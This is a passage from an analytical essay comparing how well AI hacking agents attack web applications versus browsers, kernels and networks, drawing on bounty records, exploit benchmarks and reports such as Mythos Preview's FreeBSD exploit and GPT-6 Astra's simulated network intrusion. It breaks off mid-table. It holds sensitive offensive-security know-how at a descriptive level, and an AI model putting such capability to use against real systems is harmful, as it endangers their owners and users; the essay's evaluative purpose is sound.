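Target choice also seems to shape what AI finds outside bug bounties. Google's threat analysts studied public records of flaws disclosed between January 2025 and August 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the AI-discovered flaws as low risk, and 69% of the rest. The analysts think the pattern "largely likely reflects how research programs scope and deploy these systems", because those programs have AI agents examine infrastructure and the boundaries between levels of privilege.

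The analysts didn't test this interpretation, but they have no obvious reason to play down what AI can do. Their interpretation also fits the contrast with HackerOne, since systems find serious flaws in infrastructure when people send them to audit it and XSS when people send them to thousands of websites.

Google's data also have a selection effect. Markovic notes that companies often fix AI-discovered flaws in their online services without requesting an entry in the public records. Many of the XSS flaws that Google's PageBreak found in the company's own applications may be missing for this reason. If so, public records understate how concentrated AI's discoveries are on websites, while bounty records overstate it.

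Researchers make similar choices when they build benchmarks. CVE-Bench, one of the 19 benchmarks that He and colleagues list, consists of 40 known flaws, all in web applications. XBOW's 104 commissioned challenges and the 30 challenges that Bouchari and colleagues used were also all web challenges. Such tests can't show whether a system is better at hacking websites than at hacking anything else.

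Some tests do not have this bias. The same survey lists CyberGym, with 1,507 known flaws in open-source software, and ExploitGym, with 898 tasks that cover ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and operating system kernels. Contest archives also contain few web challenges. Websites are prominent mainly in tests that imitate penetration tests or bug bounties, probably because the real ones involve so many websites.

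Source-code reports tripled in HackerOne's 2026 data, which may mean that the mix of targets in bug bounties is changing. HackerOne gives the growth but not the totals, so these reports may still be a small part of the record. If the view is right and programs open more source code to testing, the share of XSS in hackbots' reports should fall even if the systems' abilities stay the same.

### Fixed tests and the order of events

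When researchers set a test's targets in advance, target choice can't explain why a system does better on some flaws than on others. Every flaw in such a test is present and within the system's reach, and no rival can report it first, so the differences mostly reflect how often the system detects each flaw.

Several results of this kind suggest real differences in ability. An ordinary agent missed most of the access-control flaws that Duarte and colleagues tested, and the models in Meta's report failed most of the exercises in exploiting compiled programs, while GPT-5.5 missed few of the flaws in XBOW's tests on open-source web applications. These tests used different models, budgets and levels of help, so the results aren't directly comparable. The researchers also chose which flaws to include, and a set of hard IDORs will make any system look bad at finding them. But the choice of exercises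 probably doesn't fully explain a difference this large.

XBOW's search of Docker Hub allows a more direct comparison of two types of web flaw, XSS and SQL injection. The system made the same number of attempts at each, so XBOW's priorities mattered much less than on HackerOne. It reported about 90 XSS flaws and at most one SQL injection flaw, whereas XSS outnumbers SQL injection by only 11 to 1 in HackerOne's reports. Neglect of SQL injection can't explain this result, so either these applications contained very few such flaws, perhaps because many had no suitable database, or the system was worse at finding them.

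Another objection is that the view may have cause and effect backwards, because developers may have chosen websites as targets after early systems worked there. XBOW's history partly supports this, since the company entered its system on HackerOne only after good results on web exercises and open-source web applications. If the first results had been poor, XBOW might well have tried something else.

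But XBOW chose web exercises before it had any results to guide the choice. It also had commercial reasons to continue with websites. One commenter in the Hacker News thread saw a huge market for tools that find easy flaws cheaply, because there are too few skilled people and they don't want the work. A company could reasonably start with websites for this reason even if its system were equally good at attacking browsers.

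The best way to separate the systems' ability from their operators' choice of targets would have been to give an early 2025 system equal time on websites and on other software, but no such test has been published. Anthropic's researchers concentrated on memory corruption flaws instead of websites, and Claude found many of them, but the researchers used newer models than XBOW had during its rise on HackerOne.

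## Whether web applications are still the strongest area

All four explanations assume that autonomous systems do best against web applications. That was reasonable in 2025, but many of the most striking results of 2026 involved browsers, operating systems and company networks.

Web applications could be the strongest area for AI systems in three senses. The systems may report more flaws in web applications than in other software, succeed more often against them than against other targets of equal difficulty, or come closer to human experts on them than elsewhere. Any one of these can be true without the others, and the bounty record is evidence mainly for the first.

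### Memory corruption in 2026

The best-known evidence against web applications still being the strongest area comes from Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview. An older model, Opus 4.6, had exploited the flaws it found in Firefox's JavaScript engine only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment. In another 29 cases, it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values a program is working on.

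Anthropic had reported only 112 flaws to Firefox's developers, so many of the 181 exploits must attack the same flaws. They also attack the JavaScript engine on its own. Firefox normally runs this engine in a sandbox, which limits the damage if an attacker takes it over. Anthropic says Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment without the sandbox and some other protections, and Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the same test. The increase from 2 to 181 is therefore good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how often an attack would succeed on someone's computer.

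A second test used about 1,000 programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously runs fuzzers on open-source software. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got past the second step only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, full control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Ten successes in 7,000 runs is a low yield, but fuzzers had already searched these programs thoroughly.

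Mythos Preview also attacked FreeBSD, an operating system, through a 17-year-old flaw much like the one in the small C program that stores a name. Code for handling logins to a file-sharing service copied up to 400 bytes from a message into a space with only 96 bytes free. The excess could overwrite the return address. Two common defenses were missing. The compiler had not added its usual guard value to this function, and FreeBSD doesn't shuffle the addresses of its kernel, the core of the operating system. The attack was over 1,000 bytes long and only 200 bytes fitted into one message, so the model split it across six messages. The attack gave full control of the server to an attacker without an account. No person helped the model after the initial request.

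Carlini and colleagues call this flaw unusually easy to exploit. Mythos Preview had more difficulty with Linux. After several thousand scans, it had found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but the kernel's layered defenses prevented it from exploiting any of them. It did better when it started with an ordinary user's account, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to take full control of the machine.

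The model also found and exploited flaws in every major browser. In the most severe attack, visiting a web page is enough to give the attacker access to the operating system's kernel. The researchers worked with the model to build that attack, so it was not fully autonomous. Anthropic withheld the details because the flaws had not yet been fixed, so outsiders could not check them when the results came out.

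These results may have ended the web's lead even in the number of flaws. By April 2026 Anthropic had counted thousands of high- or critical-severity flaws, compared with HackerOne's 560 valid hackbot reports of all severities the year before. Humans had not reviewed most of Anthropic's findings. Outside specialists had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's total is also biased, because its researchers concentrated on memory corruption, just as XBOW concentrated on websites.

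The most direct test would be to count all the flaws AI discovered in 2026 by type. The study by Google's threat analysts comes close, but it sorts flaws by what an attacker can do with them. Half of the AI-discovered flaws allow remote code execution, which XSS normally doesn't, so XSS can hardly dominate those public records as it does the bounty record. But the public records omit many flaws in companies' own websites, so they don't show which type AI finds most often.

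### Turning known flaws into attacks

Finding a flaw and exploiting it require different skills, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested only exploitation. It gave agents 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had two hours to build an attack that ran unauthorized code and fetched a flag. Another model judged whether the attack had used the intended flaw.

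The researchers turned off standard defenses, such as memory address randomization, for the main test. They then repeated the successful tasks with the defenses on.

| Target | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, defenses on | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5, defenses on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | 107 (21%) | 25 | 71 (14%) | 10 |
| V8 | 185 | 38 (21%) | 17 | 27 (15%) | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 (6%) | 3 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
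| All | 898 | 157 (17%) | 45 | 120 (13%) | 21 |

Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks, and none of its attacks worked with the defenses on. The two best models solved about the same share of V8 tasks as of tasks on ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. The kernel was harder for both models. Its memory is hard to predict because many programs use it at once, and a crash leaves little information for the next attempt.

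In some ways, the totals understate what the models could do. Mythos Preview captured another 69 flags and GPT-5.5 another 90 by attacking a different flaw from the one they were given. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so a perfect score may not be achievable.

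*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known V8 flaws. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run code of its choice, while no other model in the same setup did this for any. For one flaw, the known exploits worked only some of the time, and Mythos Preview wrote one that worked almost every time. One of the benchmark's creators had discussed the approach it used with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, but the benchmark's creators at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd verified the results.

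The same researchers tested smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Mythos Preview exploited each of the 12 flaws in the test within eight attempts, and the simulated attacks were worth $35 million. The flaws had become public after the models' training data ended. High success rates are therefore possible outside websites and memory corruption, although 12 flaws are a small sample.

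XBOW's evaluation of Mythos Preview also covered software other than websites. Ziegler reports that it found more real flaws in Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome, with fewer false reports than earlier systems. It also found real flaws in V8's sandbox, where earlier approaches had produced only false reports, and it handled unusual firmware, the software built into devices. Ziegler gives no scores for these results, so they are hard to compare with the web results. But XBOW sells website tests, so it would have little reason to exaggerate how well a model does elsewhere.

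### Later models

Scores on these tests have risen quickly since spring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4% on ExploitGym for the new model, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. OpenAI removed the time limit for its own models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the two-hour results. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, whereas Opus 4.6 had almost stopped after 30 minutes.

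GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because models might have seen these older flaws in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% on that version. Remembering the older flaws may have raised its first score, but the newer flaws may also be harder, and OpenAI says some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer flaws, or 11.5% when it ran into fewer of the test's limits, so GPT-6 Astra was much better on recent flaws too. During the test, GPT-6 Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws.

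Success against fully protected software is harder to judge. OpenAI says experts found that GPT-6 Astra could use previously unknown flaws to run code in hardened browsers and gain extra privileges on hardened operating systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws across a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". High benchmark scores do not show that browsers and operating systems have become easy targets.

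### An attack on a whole network

An intruder in a company's network usually has to move through several computers and accounts. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network built to test whether models can do this alone. Its designers reviewed its security and did not plant a way in, so unlike a CTF challenge, it had no guaranteed solution.

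GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs before a technical problem stopped the twelfth, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

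The test was easier than a real intrusion in some ways. A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The Institute had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure shows that these conditions didn't guarantee success. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience now.

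Defenders would most hinder a model that is easy to detect. In Irregular's smaller exercises, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% of the time at evasion, barely more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy left out evasion, the area where Irregular found the least progress.

The result weakens the premise, because a system that can take over a carefully designed network is not limited to websites. But it doesn't show that networks have become a stronger area than websites, because company networks usually contain internal web applications, and an intruder may get through one of those as easily as through an outdated operating system.

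### Comparisons across contest categories

Hacking contests are one of the few places where the same models attempt both web challenges and other kinds. Lee and colleagues reported their NYU CTF Bench results by category, averaged over three models and two scaffolds. Readers can also work out from the individual scores how many challenges each category contained.

| Category | Challenges | Average solved |
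|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 26.7% |
| Reverse engineering | 47 | 18.4% |
| Web | 15 | 17.8% |
| Binary exploitation | 34 | 10.8% |
| Cryptography | 50 | 10.3% |
| Forensics | 14 | 4.8% |

Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does, and binary exploitation means attacking one, often through memory corruption. The web came third, so these results don't show that it is the strongest area. But there were only 15 web challenges, so the ranking could easily change. The web average would have been 24% if every combination of model and scaffold had solved one more of them, or 11%, about the same as for binary exploitation, if each had solved one fewer.

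Some of the failures had little to do with understanding security. Attacks on compiled programs often stalled because a script was waiting for output that never came, and code-breaking scripts sometimes never finished. A better scaffold would stop such a script and let the model try again. The three models are also far behind current ones.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes how the order changed later. The researchers, at the University of Warwick, followed contests in the 2025–26 season, drew on their own experience as players and interviewed three other players. They conclude that models mastered ordinary cryptography challenges first, because these are mostly text and code that a model can test locally. Web challenges were still in transition in mid-2026. Models took longest to make headway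 on binary exploitation, but then improved at it fastest.

They attribute the sudden change to scaffolds, which removed several obstacles at once. Early models couldn't read compiled programs or operate a debugger. Scaffolds gave them tools for both and let them recover from a wrong first guess. In the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a contest known for its hard binary challenges, models solved all of them except a difficult attack on the Linux kernel.

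If the account is right, the web had already fallen behind binary exploitation in contests by mid-2026. Macaulay and colleagues say that models could increasingly handle standard SQL injection and predictable IDORs, but still struggled with business rules specific to one application and with race conditions, where the outcome depends on exact timing, as with the invented shop's discount code. Standard attacks on compiled programs resemble many published examples, which makes them easier for models. The researchers think browser attacks have become easier too because browsers attract so much published research.

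The evidence for this order is fairly weak. Macaulay and colleagues mostly observed teams that used AI, so it isn't always clear how much the people contributed. They acknowledge that their three interviews are illustrations, not a survey. They also say earlier benchmarks show models doing well at cryptography and forensics and badly at binary exploitation. But on NYU CTF Bench, one of the benchmarks they name, Lee and colleagues reported the lowest results in cryptography and forensics.

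Their account of which challenges are hard for AI is also partly about format. At Insomni'hack, another contest, the best team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The other three were an eight-gigabyte challenge that organizers had to hand out physically, a video game on a physical console, and one that required players to manipulate the organizers in person. None of these shows that websites or any other kind of software are difficult for models.

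The limit they describe for cryptography probably won't last either. They argue that models can't produce the new mathematics that the hardest challenges require, but OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous bound of 240.

Some contest benchmarks have become too easy to show which areas a model is strongest in. Mythos Preview solved all 40 challenges in Cybench, which are drawn from four contests, on its first attempt. It therefore scored 100% in every category, though some categories could still be far easier for it than others. Irregular's perfect scores for network attacks and exploitation have the same limitation.

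Very hard tests are no better for ranking, because every model scores close to zero. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Reveree* by measuring how far an agent gets through eight stages of reverse engineering. They tested nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families on 88 challenges. On the hard ones, the agents could usually map out the program but got stuck trying to understand what it did, and more time or money rarely helped. The same method could in principle compare progress on websites and compiled programs, but only if the stages meant the same thing in both.

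### A copy of the program

Most of the memory corruption results depend on a level of access to the program that testers of live websites rarely have. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the source code and a working copy of each program. The model could add its own debugging code, and crash and restart the program any number of times. Wang and colleagues gave their agents the source code and an input that already triggered the flaw.

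Source code isn't essential, however. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct the source of programs whose developers don't publish it, then search both the reconstruction and the original program for flaws. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave full control of smartphones. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes a test on flaws in Firefox and the Windows kernel that became public after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview could turn new flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code.

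Later models are even better at working without source code. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks on its first attempt and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%.

These tests do require a copy of the program. Anyone can install Windows or Firefox and attack it offline, but a bank's website runs on the bank's own servers. A tester sees only what the server returns, can't restart it after a mistake, and has to avoid harming real customers. Ziegler adds that many exploitable flaws come from how an organization has configured and combined its software, so they wouldn't appear in the application's source code anyway.

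The best remaining evidence that web applications are the strongest area comes from black-box testing, in which autonomous systems attack live targets from outside. Most of the publicly recorded targets are still websites, and no comparable record exists for memory corruption. A wrong guess in a memory corruption attack can crash the target, so operators have good reason not to let an agent practice on someone else's live server. The web's lead in black-box testing may therefore reflect what operators can safely permit as much as what the systems can do.

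### Success at equal difficulty

Three models tested on both XBOW's web benchmark and ExploitGym in spring 2026 exploited a much larger share of the web flaws. Opus 4.6 exploited 82% of the web flaws and 1.7% of those in ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 exploited 90% and 13%, and Mythos Preview roughly 90% and 17%. The web test was harder in one respect, because the system had to find each flaw itself, while ExploitGym gave agents a description of it.

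But XBOW's system had tools built for attacking websites, while Wang and colleagues provided no special tools for exploitation. Some of the flaws in ExploitGym may also be impossible to exploit. Attacking a browser engine is more work than attacking most websites, for people as well as for models.

A fairer comparison would match tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In XBOW's 2024 test, the human testers had an average of 23 minutes per web challenge, and the best solved 85%. Penetration testers told Anthropic that some exploits Mythos Preview wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. If many of ExploitGym's tasks would also take a person weeks, solving 13% of them could show more ability than solving 90% of short web tasks. Neither ExploitGym nor XBOW's later benchmark includes human times, so there is no way to make this comparison properly.

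From Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.5, the web score rose by 8 percentage points and the ExploitGym score by nearly 12. These gains suggest that the systems succeeded early against websites, and against other software within a year or two. They don't prove that ability grew faster outside the web, because the web score was already close to its maximum.

Costs vary too much to show a difference either. Adam Kues's attack on WordPress used about $25 of a subscription. Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and found several dozen flaws, the worst of which lets an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Kues's $25 is likewise the cost of one successful attempt.

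### The gap to human experts

An autonomous system matched a top human tester on short web challenges as early as 2024. By 2026 the claims for memory corruption were more dramatic. A model reportedly did weeks of expert work in hours, and Mythos Preview carried out a V8 attack that two specialists had considered too complicated to try. Many people can find an ordinary XSS flaw, but few can write exploits like these, so a model that can is ahead of nearly everyone in computer security.

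These comparisons have weaknesses. The testers estimated how long they would have needed, but nobody timed them. The V8 attack was one striking success among many attempts. In May, people still did better on some of the same targets. ExploitGym takes part of its Linux kernel set from kernelCTF, a program that pays people for working kernel exploits, so human specialists had already exploited all of those flaws. Mythos Preview solved only 12 of the 193 kernel tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 22, although they had two hours, much less than a specialist would normally take.

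The gap between autonomous systems and human testers may vary most on websites. A model can try known XSS inputs on thousands of sites, far more than any human could, but an experienced tester may still be better at noticing that a discount breaks a shop's own rules. In memory corruption, specialists and models share the clear goal of controlling the program, and models have improved at this very quickly. Human testers may therefore keep an advantage on some web flaws for longer than on many browser flaws, even though autonomous systems first became known for attacking websites.

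## Which web flaws are found and which are missed

If autonomous hacking systems succeed because their models can build websites, they should miss different flaws than if they succeed because web attacks are easy to check. The flaws they find and miss can therefore help separate the four explanations. Tests where researchers chose the flaws in advance are more useful for this than bounty records, which depend on both what a system can find and what it looked for.

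Proponents haven't spelled out what these views imply for each type of flaw. The table gives a rough interpretation of the success rates each view would predict in a fixed test.

| | Hacking is close to building | Models learned from published attacks | Web attacks are easy to check | People chose websites as targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | High | High | High | Equal |
| SQL injection | High | High | High | Equal |
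| IDOR | High | High | Fairly low | Equal |
| Logic flaw | Medium | Low | Very low | Equal |
| Race condition | Medium | Medium | Low | Equal |
| What should help most | Source code | Recognizing the software or the technique | A mechanical test of success | Instructions on where to look and for what |

The views differ most on IDORs. Developers often write ownership checks and many guides cover IDORs, so they should be easy to find if success depends on either coding skill or published attacks. But checking an IDOR requires a second account and some idea of who may see what. If ease of checking matters most, success should fall steeply from XSS to logic flaws even when the system has the source code, because a validator can't determine from the code what the owner intended. If only the choice of targets matters, success should be about equal across the five types once researchers hold the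 targets constant.

### Thirty challenges without published solutions

Bouchari and colleagues took their 30 challenges, which cover 14 types of flaw, from XBOW's set of 104. XBOW has not released official solutions, and the researchers first solved all 30 by hand so they could tell where each agent went wrong. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, solved 19, as many as the researchers' own best system, and both failed on the same types of flaw.

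| Flaw | Challenges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IDOR | 4 | Apparently all solved |
| Path traversal | 4 | Apparently all solved |
| XSS | 3 | All recognized, none exploited |
| Command injection | 3 | Failed during long exchanges with the site |
| Business logic | 3 | Missed |
| Blind SQL injection | 1 | Failed during a long exchange with the site |
| Race condition | 1 | Failed |

The researchers describe the failures by type and don't list the successes. The types they describe as failing contain 11 challenges, exactly the number left unsolved, so the IDOR and path traversal challenges were apparently among the 19 successes.

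These results are almost the reverse of the bounty record, in which XSS made up 78% of valid hackbot reports. XSS is easy to check only with a browser, and neither of these systems had one.

The SQL injection challenge was "blind", meaning the site never displays the data and the attacker has to infer it piece by piece from small differences in the replies. The agents lost track as the exchange grew longer. They failed the logic challenges because they kept looking for technical faults such as injection instead of working out how the application was supposed to behave.

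*Mako* (2026) shows that these limits were temporary. It records a successful run on each of XBOW's 104 challenges, including the 30 that Bouchari and colleagues used. The Mako system could confirm XSS in a browser, and its successful runs took a median of seven turns on the 23 XSS challenges and eight on the 15 IDOR challenges. This suggests that an IDOR is about as quick to exploit as XSS once a system has suitable tools, though the medians don't show how often the system failed first.

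But an IDOR is much easier to check in a practice challenge than on a real site. The flag is in another user's data, so finding it confirms that the attack worked, and the agent doesn't have to determine whether one customer was allowed to see another's order. The similar times for XSS and IDORs therefore fit the checking view quite well, because the flag provides a clear test of success for both.

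Some kinds of XSS are harder to exploit than others. Three older models, tested with the system in *AWE*, exploited reflected XSS every time. They succeeded only 50% to 67% of the time on stored XSS when the site had a content security policy, which restricts which scripts the browser may run.

### Reproducing 80 known flaws

Real applications present problems that practice challenges don't. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents the source code of real web software and a public description of a flaw in it. The agent had to get the application running, find the flaw, write an attack and show that it worked. The researchers compared 20 agents and tested the best three on 80 flaws. The most successful combination, the coding agent OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced about 23% of the flaws within three attempts.

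| Flaw | Got the application running | Wrote an attack that ran | Reproduced the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Cross-site request forgery | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Path traversal | 45% | 82% | 36% |
| XSS | 21% | 79% | 16% |
| Server-side request forgery | 15% | 77% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | 8% | 67% | 8% |
| SQL injection | 8% | 25% | 0% |

The middle column comes from a separate stage in which the researchers told the agent where the flaw was. An attack that ran without errors did not necessarily trigger the flaw.

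Prototype pollution is a flaw in JavaScript programs that lets an attacker change properties shared by many objects. It usually occurs in small libraries, which are easy to install. An application with an SQL injection flaw needs a working database, and often other services too. The success rates follow the ease of setting up the software so closely that they are a poor measure of the models' skill at each type of attack.

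A second experiment supports this interpretation. Liu and colleagues tested the agents on 12 SQL injection flaws and varied how much login help they gave. OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 67% of the flaws when it received a login token, 50% when it was told to log in itself, and 8% when it had no login information. The 0% in the main test was therefore mostly a failure of setup and login. The researchers had also barred the agents from using a browser, which made logging in harder.

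One result weakly supports the view that models learned from published attacks. The same combination reproduced 39% of the flaws in PHP applications but only 11% in TypeScript, a stricter relative of JavaScript. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the large amount of published security research on PHP. But they also say that PHP is simpler, and the two sets of applications may have contained different kinds of flaws.

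### A stored XSS flaw that every model missed

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, avoided the setup problem by having models only read code. They gave six models the source code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw that an attacker could exploit without logging in. They used five prompts and repeated every test three times.

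Each model found the path traversal flaw at least once. None found the stored XSS flaw in any of its 15 attempts, even when prompted to look for stored XSS. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, finding the known flaw in 63% of its attempts.

The test used only one plugin for each type of flaw, so the result may reflect one unusually well-hidden XSS flaw. It is still evidence against the idea that models find XSS easily just because they were trained on web code and descriptions of many similar flaws. The models could not run the plugin and check what a browser did with its output, which would probably have helped a great deal with this type of flaw.

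Prompts that named the type of flaw generally worked better than open-ended ones. Given one open-ended prompt, Claude listed 48 findings in a single report. Neef and colleagues counted only the known flaw as a success, so some of the other findings may have been real flaws.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A system can fail because it never notices a flaw or because it can't turn the flaw into an attack. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure these two failures separately in *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation*. They tested five open-source systems, all running on Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 known web flaws. Each system first had to name the flaw by its identifier in the public CVE catalogue. If it couldn't, the researchers gave it the identifier and let it attempt the attack.

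They also ran the tests with and without a knowledge base, which contained templates for known attacks.

| | Identified the flaw | Exploited the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Without the knowledge base | 48–58% | 48–66% |
| With the knowledge base | 84–90% | 62–90% |

Most of the systems were little or no better at exploiting flaws than at finding them when both were tested under the same conditions. Without the knowledge base, four of the five exploited flaws at most two percentage points more often than they identified them, and with it, none exploited more flaws than it identified. Yu and colleagues conclude that the systems are much better at exploiting flaws, because the best one exploited 90% when told the flaw, while the systems identified only about half on their own. This comparison is misleading because the 90% also required attack templates, while the figure for finding flaws comes from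 tests without the knowledge base.

Identifying a CVE number is also an odd measure of finding a flaw, because it rewards a system for recognizing software with a known problem, and a previously unknown flaw has no number. The study does show that a system can exploit a flaw it failed to identify. This happened in 51 cases without the knowledge base, after the system was told which flaw it was.

The templates increased the share of flaws exploited by 8 to 24 percentage points, depending on the system. This supports the view that published attacks help, at least against known flaws. The 50 flaws came from a set of 70 that included 13 access-control problems and five that involved configuration or business logic. Yu and colleagues don't report success rates by type, so readers can't check their suggestion that systems which keep a map of the whole site are better at IDORs.

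The results on the 30 challenges are better evidence that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it, at least in that set. The planner that Bouchari and colleagues built recognized the flaw in 23 challenges and missed it in seven. The rest of the system exploited 19 of the 23 recognized flaws. Three of the four it failed to exploit were in the XSS challenges, for which it had no browser.

### When agents must choose where to look

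*Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, by Irregular and the cloud security company Wiz, describes a trial that varied how much choice the agents had. The two companies built 10 websites with flaws modeled on real incidents, and an experienced penetration tester first solved them all. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then each solved the same nine.

The table shows some of the challenges. The costs include failed runs, and the bounties are those listed for the flaws behind the challenges.

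| Flaw | AI cost per success | Bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Stored XSS | Under $1 | $18,000 |
| IDOR | Under $1 | $3,000 |
| Server-side request forgery | $1–$10 | $27,500 |
| Session logic flaw | $1–$10 | $20,000 |
| Open folder of uploaded files | $1–$10 | $5,000 |
| Passwords or keys in public code | Not solved | $12,000 |

As in Mako's results, the IDOR was about as easy as the XSS flaw. The site had left its API documentation exposed, so the agents could read which requests the API accepted. The agents could also exploit the logic flaw, though it took more attempts and they succeeded in only some of their runs.

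The agents had more trouble with two flaws that take almost no technical skill to exploit once found. One site left its "uploads" folder open to anyone. A human tester would normally find this early with a standard tool that tries long lists of common names. The agents wrote their own lists, and when these didn't include "uploads", they moved on to more sophisticated attacks. The unsolved challenge required searching the history of the target's public code on GitHub, which none of the agents did.

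The companies then gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and told them to look for flaws anywhere on it. The agents solved fewer challenges, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. They jumped between sites and often abandoned promising leads, whereas a human tester narrowed the search after finding something interesting.

In an investigation for one of Wiz's customers, the agent received three web addresses and spent about an hour and 500 actions on complicated attacks against them, without success. A human investigator then searched a much longer list of possible addresses and found a management page with a default password in about five minutes. The comparison slightly favors the human, who had watched the agent fail and knew that the three addresses were probably a dead end. Still, the case shows how much an agent's starting information can limit its search.

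Wiz Research and Irregular also warn that the flags helped the agents by clearly showing when an attack had succeeded. Without such a sign, agents reported more false findings and exaggerated minor ones. Real sites don't provide one, so the low cost of finding the IDOR and the logic flaw is probably not a good guide to the cost of finding similar flaws there.

### Access control with the source code

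The best 2026 test of access control alone is by Duarte and colleagues. It used 30 real flaws: 15 IDORs, 10 cases with no permission check, and five other access-control failures. ABSENTIA found 19 of the 30, and an ordinary agent using the same model found three.

The ordinary agent mostly failed because it stopped too early. The median application had 220 routes (addresses and the code that handles requests to them), but the agent used an average of only 59 of its 200 allowed turns. It declared itself finished in 24 of the 30 runs and ran out of room for more text in the other six.

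The same model found 18 of the 30 flaws when it examined every route separately. ABSENTIA's other step, in which the model works out what each route should guarantee, raised the total only to 19 but reduced the average number of reports per application from 119 to 77.

So MiniMax-2.5, which is much weaker than the best current models, could recognize most of these flaws when someone pointed it to the right code. This fits the view that hacking is close to building, since spotting a missing ownership check is ordinary work for a developer. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, reported 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes the system had located, compared with 19 for MiniMax-2.5. That difference could be due to chance.

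ABSENTIA also produced many doubtful reports. A second model confirmed about half of its findings, and a human reviewer confirmed 42% of a smaller sample. The ordinary agent made only six reports per application, and the second model confirmed 74% of them. An operator can therefore find many more access-control flaws by accepting many more false alarms. A company checking its own code might accept them, but bounty programs would soon object to a hackbot that sent each of them 77 reports. This may be an important reason IDORs are so rare in the bounty record even though models can recognize them.

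Two standard code scanners, CodeQL and Semgrep, found none of the 30 flaws, although Semgrep issued 6,398 warnings. Such scanners can often find injection flaws because the same rule applies to every application: user input must not reach a database query or a page unless the code has made it safe. But access rules, such as who may read an invoice, differ between applications. The language model's main advantage here was that it could infer a plausible access rule from the code.

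### Logic flaws with and without the source code

Yang and colleagues give the most useful detection rates for logic flaws. AnonVul, their set of 132 known flaws in real applications, includes many access-control flaws as well as flaws in how an application handles a sequence of steps. Every agent attempted each flaw once without the source code and once with it.

| Model | Without source code | With source code |
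|---|---|---|
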